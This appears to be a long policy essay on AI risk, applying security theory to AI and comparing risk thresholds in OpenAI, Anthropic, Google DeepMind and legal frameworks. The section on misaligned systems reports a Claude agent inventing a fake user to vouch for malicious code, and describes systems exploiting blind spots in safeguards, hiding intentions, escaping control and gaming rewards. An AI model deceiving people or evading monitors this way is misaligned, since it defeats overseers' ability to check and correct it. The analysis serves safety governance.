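Buzan accepted some insecurity mainly because rivals react when a state tries to make itself completely safe. This reason does not apply to accidents, since testing a model more thoroughly does not cause it to have more faults. For accidents, the reasons to stop short of perfect safety are the ones regulators use: further precautions cost too much, or they would mean losing the benefits of the activity.

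A government also cannot deter an accident or negotiate with one, but this means that a country can reduce the risk alone. Suppose that two countries are each building superintelligence. A careless project has a 5% chance of losing control of it and a careful one has a 1% chance, and either failure would endanger everyone. If both are careless, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.8% (1 − 0.95²). If one becomes careful, the chance falls to about 6% (1 − 0.95 × 0.99), even if the other country does nothing. If both are careful, it is about 2%.

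The careful country has made itself safer from accidents without anyone's agreement, which is rarely possible in an arms race. But it still faces the 5% risk from the other country, and it may fall behind. If it fears falling behind more than it fears an accident, it will become careless again. Rivalry between states can therefore cause accidents even when neither state wants to harm the other.

AI also differs from a rival state's weapons in that it can benefit the country it threatens. Fifty tanks on the border do nothing for that country, so its government would be glad to see them disappear. A model that could help a terrorist design a virus might also help a hospital develop a vaccine. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nuclear technology brought a new source of energy as well as the bomb. But a government can have power stations without warheads because they are separate objects,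 whereas an AI model's dangerous capability may be the same as its useful one.

The companies that create the risk also differ from Buzan's states in having a government above them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have reason to fear falling behind the others, much as states do in an arms race, but the American government can inspect them all, require licences or impose the same delay on everyone. Anarchy, in Buzan's sense, exists only between governments. It gives each government a reason to regulate its own companies lightly while foreign competitors continue, but it does not prevent a government from acting.

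### Would a misaligned system be an adversary?

A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, is neither a rival state nor an ordinary accident. Hendrycks and colleagues list uncontrolled AI beside rival states and terrorists as a threat to national security. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), object to treating AI like a separate species. Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, repeats an earlier prediction in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that failed alignment is much more likely to cause a catastrophe than "sci-fi-style" malignant agency is.

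Failed alignment can resemble hostile behaviour, because a system can work against people without malice. The Claude agent that invented a second user to vouch for its malicious code was only trying to finish a task, and it deceived people because they were an obstacle to that.

The important question for engineers is whether a system adapts to their defences. Suppose that two safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss only one dangerous action in 10,000. That calculation works for a faulty valve, because a valve can't adapt to inspections. But a capable system that has worked out what both safeguards miss can choose such an action every time, so the figure of 1 in 10,000 no longer applies. Anyone who designs safeguards for such a system should assume an intelligent opponent, whatever they believe about its inner life.

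A government can deter another because both have cities, armies and leaders they want to keep, and it can sign treaties because the other government will still be there to be held to them. Nobody knows what a misaligned system would value. Threatening to switch it off might restrain it or might teach it to hide its intentions, and a promise from one copy might not bind the others. It therefore makes sense to defend against such a system as one would against an adversary, but not to rely on deterring it. In the MAIM scheme, the threat of sabotage is meant to restrain the governments running AI projects, so it offers no protection once a system has escaped from all of them.

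### Reducing vulnerability

Buzan's distinction between threats and vulnerabilities still applies despite all these changes, because it doesn't depend on the threat being a state. People can make themselves harder to hurt without knowing who or what might hurt them. The table gives examples for the main kinds of danger from AI.

| Danger | Reducing the threat | Reducing the vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
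| A terrorist uses a model to design a virus | Train models to refuse, and keep their weights from thieves | Make vaccines faster and improve ventilation |
| Criminals use a model to attack a hospital | Detect the criminals and close their accounts | Repair the hospital's software and keep backups offline |
| An AI agent that helps run a power grid fails | Test the agent more thoroughly | Train staff to run the grid by hand |
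| A system escapes its makers' control | Delay the training of more capable systems | Secure the computers it could copy itself onto |

Kapoor and colleagues call the measures in the last column resilience, and in November 2026 they founded a research organisation partly to study how to strengthen it. If capable models stay as widely available as they expect, somebody will eventually have a dangerous one, and the consequences will depend on how well everyone else has prepared. A hospital with offline backups can recover its files whether a criminal, a foreign government or a malfunctioning agent deleted them.

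Resilience also avoids most of the trouble Buzan found in military defence. A missile shield can frighten a neighbour because it might protect an attacker, but nobody feels threatened by a hospital's backups. There are exceptions, such as a model that finds flaws in software so that the software's owners can repair them. It will find the same flaws for an attacker, and other governments may not believe that its purpose is defensive.

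Vulnerability can increase even if models become no more dangerous. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is coming to depend on AI for its core functions faster than anyone can guard against the risks. A power company that replaces its experienced operators with an AI system may save money every year but find during a failure that nobody remembers how to run the grid. A policy based only on what the newest models can do would not account for this vulnerability.

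The case for resilience is weakest for loss of control. Hospitals and power companies improve their defences largely by learning from attacks and failures, but a catastrophe that ended human control would leave nobody able to use the lesson. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to making the status quo a goal in itself. They think people do this when they resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

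Buzan told states to give equal weight to reducing threats and reducing vulnerabilities. For AI, there is no particular reason to weight them equally. Baldwin's approach of spending the next pound wherever it does most good is more useful here. That will often mean building resilience against misuse and accidents, where cheap precautions have yet to be taken, and working on the AI systems themselves to guard against loss of control.

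### Who acts for humanity?

A country that repairs its own hospitals benefits directly, so its government has a reason to pay. A danger to everyone is harder to deal with, because no government answers to humanity as a whole. Buzan and Wæver (2009) took up this problem of scale in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*. Until then they had concentrated on what they called the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups treat one another as friends or enemies. These groups can easily present each other as threats, but someone who speaks for the security of the whole world has trouble finding an audience.

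They introduced the term macrosecuritization for cases above this level, in which people accept one overriding danger and organise many smaller security issues around it. The Cold War is the standard example. Local conflicts in Africa and Asia became part of a single struggle, and governments judged them by which side would gain. In his interview with Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada, Buzan said that the war on terrorism was "bidding" to become another macrosecuritization. Both had an enemy, which made them much easier to explain to the public than a danger like an asteroid.

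Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why states fail to treat dangers to humanity in this way. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy with humankind as its referent object, which would rely on mutual restraint and resilience and be planned over generations. His doctoral dissertation examined attempts to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the making of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. He died in a fire in 2023, just after finishing the dissertation, and the online memorial *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* includes his summary of it.

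Sears found that the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Their leaders have room to cooperate when they see a technology mainly as a danger to humanity, but if they see it mainly as a danger to their own nation, they fear "the Other" more than the technology, and each tries to get ahead. He thought their view depends on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence interested groups at home have, and what leaders personally believe about the threat. All three conditions look unfavourable for cooperation on AI. The technology may upset the balance between the United States and China, some of the world's richest companies have an interest in the outcome, and experts still give leaders very different estimates of the danger.

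A later study of the atomic bomb, which its writer describes in the forum post *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, builds on Sears and gives a reason to worry about this disagreement. When scientists invented nuclear weapons, people could not agree on whether the weapons endangered all humanity, or on whether they required extraordinary measures. The writer thinks this helps explain why states built the weapons and still have them, and that the same may happen with AI.

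Three cases are too few to establish a general law, and biological weapons don't fit the pattern neatly. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first gave up their biological weapons for reasons of national security and negotiated the convention afterwards. The United States ended its programme because it did not want its adversaries to acquire such weapons, and this made everyone safer. But rivalry did much to undermine the convention, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up an enormous programme.

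The two ways of thinking about security also converge when the danger is great enough. Lewis-Jones (2025) makes this point about nuclear weapons in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*. National security aims above all at survival, so a government that helps to end civilisation has failed by its own standard. Lewis-Jones recommends better relations between the great powers and a return to common security, the idea that Palme's commission promoted in 1982. For AI, this would mean persuading each government that an uncontrolled system threatens its own country first.

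In *Existential security*, a commentary with the same main title as Sears's article, Hobson and Corry (2023) are more worried about success. They ask who would define "humanity" and decide what its protection requires. People differ greatly in their exposure to extreme risks and their contribution to them, and a policy for the whole species can hide this. They fear that in practice "a global security elite" would carry out such a policy within the existing international hierarchy. Buzan had a similar reason for distrusting world government, which was that people have no shared ideology on which to found one.

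The worry is especially relevant to AI, because the people best placed to speak for humanity include the executives building the systems. That is a reason to insist that other people have a say in the decision, but not to leave the danger to separate governments, because their companies can endanger people who never voted for any of those governments.

### Riskification

*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) argues that risks and threats call for different kinds of politics. In Corry's terms, a threat is a direct cause of harm, like an army about to invade. A risk is a condition that makes harm possible, like a weak levee or a habit of building on low ground. Emergency measures can stop an invasion, but risks change slowly and so need long-term precaution. Corry calls the process by which people come to treat an issue as a risk riskification, and he regards it as separate from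 securitization, not a milder form of it.

Abrahamsen complains that securitization theory leaves nothing between normal politics and the emergency, and Corry's idea of riskification fills that gap. It also makes sense of puzzling evidence about climate change. Oels (2012) reports that although people had often described the climate as a security issue, there was no sign of undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures. By Buzan and Wæver's standards, the securitization had failed. Corry could reply that much of what happened was riskification instead, with governments planning for harms that might be decades away.

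Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells apply a similar distinction to AI, although they call both processes securitization. Suppose tests show that a new model is close to being able to help build a biological weapon. A government that treats this as a threat might seize the laboratory. A government that treats it as a risk might require a safety margin that makes companies stop well before a model reaches the dangerous ability. In ordinary politics, the government would weigh the danger against the model's benefits, as with any other product. HSE's scheme combines the last two approaches by setting a ceiling on risk and weighing costs below it.

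Many of the dangers from AI are conditions of the kind Corry has in mind, such as poor security at a company, pressure to release models early, or a hospital's dependence on a single supplier. A few weeks of emergency powers won't remove them. But if Christiano is right that a takeover could happen within three years, a long-term programme of precaution that takes a decade to build up would arrive too late. And a system that is already copying itself onto other computers is a direct cause of harm that calls for an emergency response.

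Riskification has its own dangers. An emergency usually ends, and people can then demand their freedoms back, but the conditions that make a disaster possible may never go away. Hobson and Corry warn that mixing the two ideas could make exceptional measures permanent. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world", which considers global surveillance as a way to stop anyone from using a sufficiently destructive technology. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also warn that constant talk of risk can make people feel permanently insecure and lead them to police themselves.

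### The costs of treating AI as a security matter

Critics of security language argue more specifically that, when applied to AI, it encourages secrecy, concentrates power and makes the race more dangerous. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for evidence in 25 American texts, including government documents, statements by scientists and newspaper articles. They labelled passages by theme and counted the labels. They compared two of the government documents in detail: the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's 2019 interim report to Congress and the president, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

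| | Commission's report (2019) | Executive order (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels about militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Share of labels about regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. In a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, the share of labels about militarization was even higher, at 43.7%. Most of the scientists' statements, by contrast, named humanity as the thing in danger and called for international cooperation.

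These counts show that American institutions describe AI in very different ways, but they don't show that the descriptions changed what governments did. Naturally, a commission on national security will write about armed forces, and an order to civilian agencies will be about rules. The sample is also small and comes from a single country.

Policies proposed in the name of security are better evidence. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on relations with China recommended speeding up the development of artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a programme might well put the most powerful AI systems under the control of a few officials. If it were secret, as the original was, the secrecy would also remove much of what makes a risk tolerable in HSE's sense. People who live near a nuclear plant can read its safety case and object at an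 inquiry, but they could do neither for a project kept secret from them.

The charge about rivalry is harder to judge because the two sides view the possibility of an attack on another country's data centres in opposite ways. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat such an attack as the extreme case of what national securitization could lead to, while Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of one to restrain every country. Hendrycks and colleagues would also say that the rivalry already exists, and that governments won't stop competing because scholars describe AI in gentler terms. They have a fair point that the race exists, but that doesn't settle how fast it goes. A government that tells its public that the nation's survival depends on winning will find it harder to agree to a pause.

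Butterick objects instead that stories about rogue AI mostly express fear and do little to show which policies would work. Anyone can fix this by being more specific about the danger, whether or not they use the language of security.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the best reply to the critics, though they share many of the critics' concerns. A measure a government takes for selfish reasons can protect everyone. If the United States makes its companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, it also keeps those weights from terrorists. If it requires stricter checks on orders for dangerous DNA because it fears an attack on Americans, other countries become safer too. Governments also find it easier to start with their own agencies than with a treaty. Whether security language helps or harms therefore depends largely on whether a government uses it to reduce a shared danger or to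 defeat a rival.

Much of what governments might want to do about AI doesn't require that language. Biden's order made developers of the largest models report their training and their test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that such duties are normal for drug companies and airlines, which nobody regards as a matter of national survival. But they think a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain level of capability.

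## What limits on AI risk have companies and governments written down?

Companies and governments have written many limits on AI without declaring an emergency. Much of this work goes back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in Koessler et al.). They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

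This is worded as a tolerability limit, but the companies could still choose what to measure. A threshold could refer to what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

### From a risk to a capability

A month after the summit, Koessler and colleagues found no AI company with a clear limit on the probability and severity of harm it would accept. Other industries have had such limits for decades. American aviation regulators, for example, want the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing to be at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can compare their own estimate with that limit before an aircraft carries passengers.

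A risk threshold is defined directly in terms of what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate risks from AI reliably, and capabilities are easier to test. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to decide first how much risk is too much, then work out which capabilities would raise the risk above that level, and base release decisions mainly on whether a model has those capabilities.

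Suppose a regulator lets a model add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. Analysts believe 50 small groups attempt such an attack each year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 1 in 2,000 (50 × 0.00001 = 0.0005). A model that tripled every group's chance would raise the total to 0.0015, an increase of the full 1 in 1,000 allowed. The capability threshold is therefore a tripling of a small group's chance of success. Researchers can test whether a model reaches it by giving people harmless tasks similar to those in an attack, with and without the model's help.

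The weak point is the assumed number of groups. If 500 were trying, the same model would add a risk of 1 in 100, ten times the allowance, and testing the model would not reveal the mistake. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They also worry that a strict numerical limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. But a company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to decide, after an expensive training run, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

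They give a smaller role to a third measure, the amount of computation used in training. It is easy to measure and forecast but is a poor guide to danger, so they would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look. The European Union's AI Act does roughly this when it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties on its provider.

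Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, since this means weighing harms against benefits on other people's behalf. They meant their advice to rely on capabilities as the last of three steps. A company that starts with that step has a capability threshold to test against but no stated reason for setting it at that level.

### What experts wanted

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts what good thresholds for advanced AI systems would look like (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). They invited 379 people, most of them from a network that advises the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and 166 took part. The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

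| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| Companies should set thresholds for now, and governments later | −1.03 |
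| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts had much clearer views on who should set the limits than on what the limits should contain. Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the highest share of neutral answers to any statement. They disagreed most about whether some thresholds should be based on the amount of computation used in training. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants, one of whom objected to limits based on risk because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

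Experts from private companies agreed less than the others that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (an average of −0.08 against 0.70), a point that matters for Koessler and colleagues' method. They were also less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). These comparisons may rest on only 12 private-sector experts, since every average that Schuett and colleagues report for that group in them is a multiple of one twelfth.

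The survey also didn't include a question about whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have suggested that they were. The finding about companies is still hard to dismiss, because respondents rejected that statement more strongly than any of the other 97. Companies have nevertheless written most of the detailed thresholds that exist.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

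OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the older of the company's two documents, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI's framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical model could "introduce unprecedented new pathways", according to the news story *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). A High model needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it might do damage inside the company or if someone steals it.

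Laws in California and Europe then required companies to publish how they handle such risks, and OpenAI responded in May 2026 with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework sets a much lower threshold for a severe disaster, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It sorts models into three tiers for each main danger.

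A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known threat. The baseline is what someone could do with the tools available in 2021, so it does not rise as other AI models improve. A model reaches the third tier if it could "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if it could make a biological threat from start to finish by itself once someone had connected it to laboratory equipment.

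For cyberattacks, the third tier includes a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model would reach the company's highest level of cyber capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

The highest tier for loss of control describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. People could no longer rely on monitoring, even of the model's written reasoning, to tell whether it was evading their control. OpenAI calls most of the tiers for this danger exploratory. It has no developed tiers for harmful manipulation, such as interfering in elections, and expects to rely more on watching how people use a model after release.

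OpenAI comes close to stating a risk threshold. In the new framework, it says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. But it gives no figure for an acceptable level, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to 50 deaths or would set the limit at 1 in 100,000.

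OpenAI handles uncertainty cautiously. If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it, and it treats the results of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. HSE's assessors follow a similar rule when they assume that an accident of unknown likelihood will happen. Such a rule prevents a company from assuming a model is safe because its risks are unknown, but it doesn't determine how strong the safeguards must be.

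### Anthropic's policy

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background.

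The second threshold concerns new kinds of weapon. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so leading specialists such a project would otherwise need. Anthropic specifies weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

The third threshold covers misaligned systems that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets. A model crosses it when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that would permanently and greatly raise the chance of a later global catastrophe. For now, Anthropic mainly has in mind models used inside AI companies, which could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

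The fourth is research that AI has automated. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research seems to have doubled the rate of progress. Suppose progress normally makes training nine times more effective each year. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, making training 81 times more effective (9 × 9), not 18 times. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its Critical threshold for the same danger at a speed-up of five times over 2024, sustained for several months, so one company could reach its threshold well before the other.

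Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold, and revised it in April and July 2026. Under the July version, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI tools are speeding up research enormously but other factors are slowing it by as much, so that the overall rate stays the same. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement, and that a steady rate gives no strong reason to expect this. But a company in this position would depend on AI for most of its progress, and could cross the threshold abruptly if the other factors stopped slowing research.

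The bigger change is that Anthropic replaced its promise to pause if it reached a new level of capability without adequate protections. That promise was in the first version of the policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI. Since a complete rewrite in February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

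Anthropic recommends that AI developers across the industry make a strong argument that people who use or steal their models will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This is a risk threshold because it limits how much a model may increase the probability of a harm, although it doesn't put a number on "significantly".

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if a careful company stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be more dangerous. The argument has merit, but every company can use it. Suppose four companies each independently create a 1% chance of catastrophe in a year. The combined chance is about 3.9% (1 − 0.99⁴), and if one company stops, it drops only to about 3.0%. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would not make the world safe, but if all four carry on for that reason, the risk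 stays at 3.9%.

Anthropic partly recognises this problem. It commits to delay development until its case for safety is good enough if it has a clear lead in building a model that crosses the automated research threshold, or if all its serious competitors have strong protections. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. When Anthropic defends going ahead by comparing its risk with everyone else's, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve. Otherwise the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide.

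They base this on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Quantifying risk would be an advance on the first policies, but the policy contains no figure to compare the result with.

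Outside checks are limited too. An annual outside review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the outcomes were safe. The policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public version, although the Trust can ask for one at other times. The experts valued outsiders' ability to verify a threshold more than any other property.

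OpenAI also said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system. A safety regulator like HSE does not let a chemical works put its neighbours at greater risk just because a neighbouring works is more dangerous. HSE can take that position because it has authority over both sites, whereas no AI company has authority over its rivals.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the level for weapons of mass destruction if it helps people with modest resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. Other levels cover cyberattacks, manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. When a model reaches one, the company can release it publicly only after its governance bodies judge the argument for its safety adequate.

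Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. In the earlier example of 50 groups, a model that tripled their chances would add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. If an attack would kill 5,000 people on average, the model would add 5 expected deaths a year (0.001 × 5,000). Google DeepMind does not say how large an increase would be too large. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, it gives no probability above which it would refuse to release a model.

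### What the law adds

The European Union has gone furthest in asking companies to say what level of risk they consider acceptable. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's risk acceptance criteria require a company that signs to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one its model has not reached. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. The company must allow a margin for error and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must add protections, restrict the model or withdraw it.

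OpenAI's tiers and safety margins follow this pattern. Like HSE's scheme, the code requires a ceiling on risk and a justification for it. But HSE sets the ceiling itself, while under the code each company proposes its own and the European Commission can question it. This suits a technology that changes faster than a regulator can consult the public, but it also lets two companies with similar models work to different ceilings.

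California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's control, or doing something without meaningful human supervision that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it.

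HSE's criterion for a single industrial site also uses fifty deaths, but adds that such an accident should have a chance of no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. California's law defines the harm but sets no maximum probability, so it doesn't forbid any level of catastrophic risk. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing such risks, follow it and report serious incidents, and the state can fine those that don't.

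New York's legislature was stricter at first. Its RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have barred a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. That was a limit on tolerable risk, although courts would have had to work out what "unreasonable" meant. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, which relies on companies publishing plans and reporting incidents.

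GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe. This helps to explain why the laws have the same gap as the frameworks. Legislators required companies to have a policy and, in some cases, to follow it, but did not decide how much danger a policy may allow.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors can check whether a company has followed its rules, which the experts in the survey would welcome. But without a stated limit, auditors have no standard for judging whether the rules allow too much risk.

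### Limiting how well a model predicts text

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, suggested a different kind of limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people should limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" so that they keep control of the future. Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on a series of limits. Before passing each one, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

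They favour perplexity as a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, a language model gives a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word). To calculate perplexity, researchers multiply together the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, take the nth root, where n is the number of words, and divide 1 by the result. Suppose the four correct words in a short passage had probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. The logarithm of perplexity is also called the pretraining loss, because pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is designed to reduce it.

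Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this measure the week before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes his hope that it would "inform shared safety standards". Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agrees that it's a good candidate for one such measure. He also quotes a member of METR, which evaluates AI models, who considers it much better than measuring computation alone, since much of the recent progress has come from using computation more efficiently.

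California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer, including some that were the most capable of their time. A threshold that legislators chose in 2025 to catch the most advanced models could therefore miss some of them a year later.

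OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that was not in their training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate for METR that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. For anyone who sets limits in steps, a limit 0.15 below the best current model's log perplexity would have given safety researchers almost seven years to prepare at the old rate (0.15 ÷ 0.022), but gives them less than one at the new rate.

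Kaplan is eager to collaborate on shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures. He agrees that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. But he thinks a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning.

Perplexity is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which a limit based only on perplexity would have treated as equals. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

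A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models in the later stage. This might be worse for safety, because a model trained on rewards can learn to earn them in ways its makers didn't intend. Anthropic is also concerned, Lorica adds, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. The next models might then be much more capable than the previous ones as soon as the limit was lifted.

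The measure would also be fairly easy to game. If the test consisted of computer code, for example, a company could make its model look weaker than it was by leaving some code out of pretraining, then teach it the missing skills afterwards. Companies would at least need to run the same test on text that none of them had seen, and an independent party would have to keep that text secret.

These objections rule out perplexity as the only measure, but OpenAI didn't quite propose that. Kaplan describes Pachocki's suggestion as a set of "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Scores on difficult tasks after reinforcement learning could capture much of what perplexity misses.

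Perplexity is harder to relate to what Altman and Brockman want to limit, which is how far AI exceeds people. Language models became better than people at predicting the next word years ago, when they were still much worse at most jobs. A given perplexity therefore doesn't correspond to any particular level of human ability, let alone to a probability that people will lose control. Someone would have to establish that link with the kind of risk model Koessler and colleagues recommend.

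The proposal also leaves its most important terms open. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that didn't. They say only that the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They do answer Anthropic's worry about rivals, at least in principle, because if every company accepted the limit, none would have to keep up with a careless competitor.

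### Which kind of line each text draws

None of these texts contains an emergency threshold in Buzan's sense, because crossing one of their limits never suspends the normal rules of politics. The closest is California's legal requirement to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but the law leaves the response to the authorities' ordinary powers.

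Most of the texts are closer to tolerability limits, because they make release depend on first reducing the danger. They differ in how firm the limit is. Anthropic, for example, weighs its models' benefits against their risks and takes its competitors into account, whereas HSE would allow this only below a fixed ceiling of risk.

| Text | Harm named | Probability given | Who decides | What must follow | Kind of line |
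|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Severe risks, for each company to define | None | Each company | Reduce the risk, or do not develop or deploy | Tolerability limit, with the level left blank |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | OpenAI's leadership | Safeguards before release, or during development if Critical | Tolerability limit that may move if a rival's does |
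| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | None | OpenAI, with expert advice | No deployment above "acceptable" risk | Tolerability limit without a figure |
| Anthropic's policy | Catastrophe, such as an attack as deadly as COVID-19 | None | Chief executive and safety officer, sometimes also the board and Trust | A published case that benefits justify risks; delay in some situations | Tolerability limit only if Anthropic leads or its rivals are also careful |
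| Google DeepMind's framework | Severe harm | None | The company's governance bodies | An adequate safety argument before release | Tolerability limit without a figure |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks, including weapons and loss of control | None | The company, supervised by the Commission | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Tolerability limit that the company fills in |
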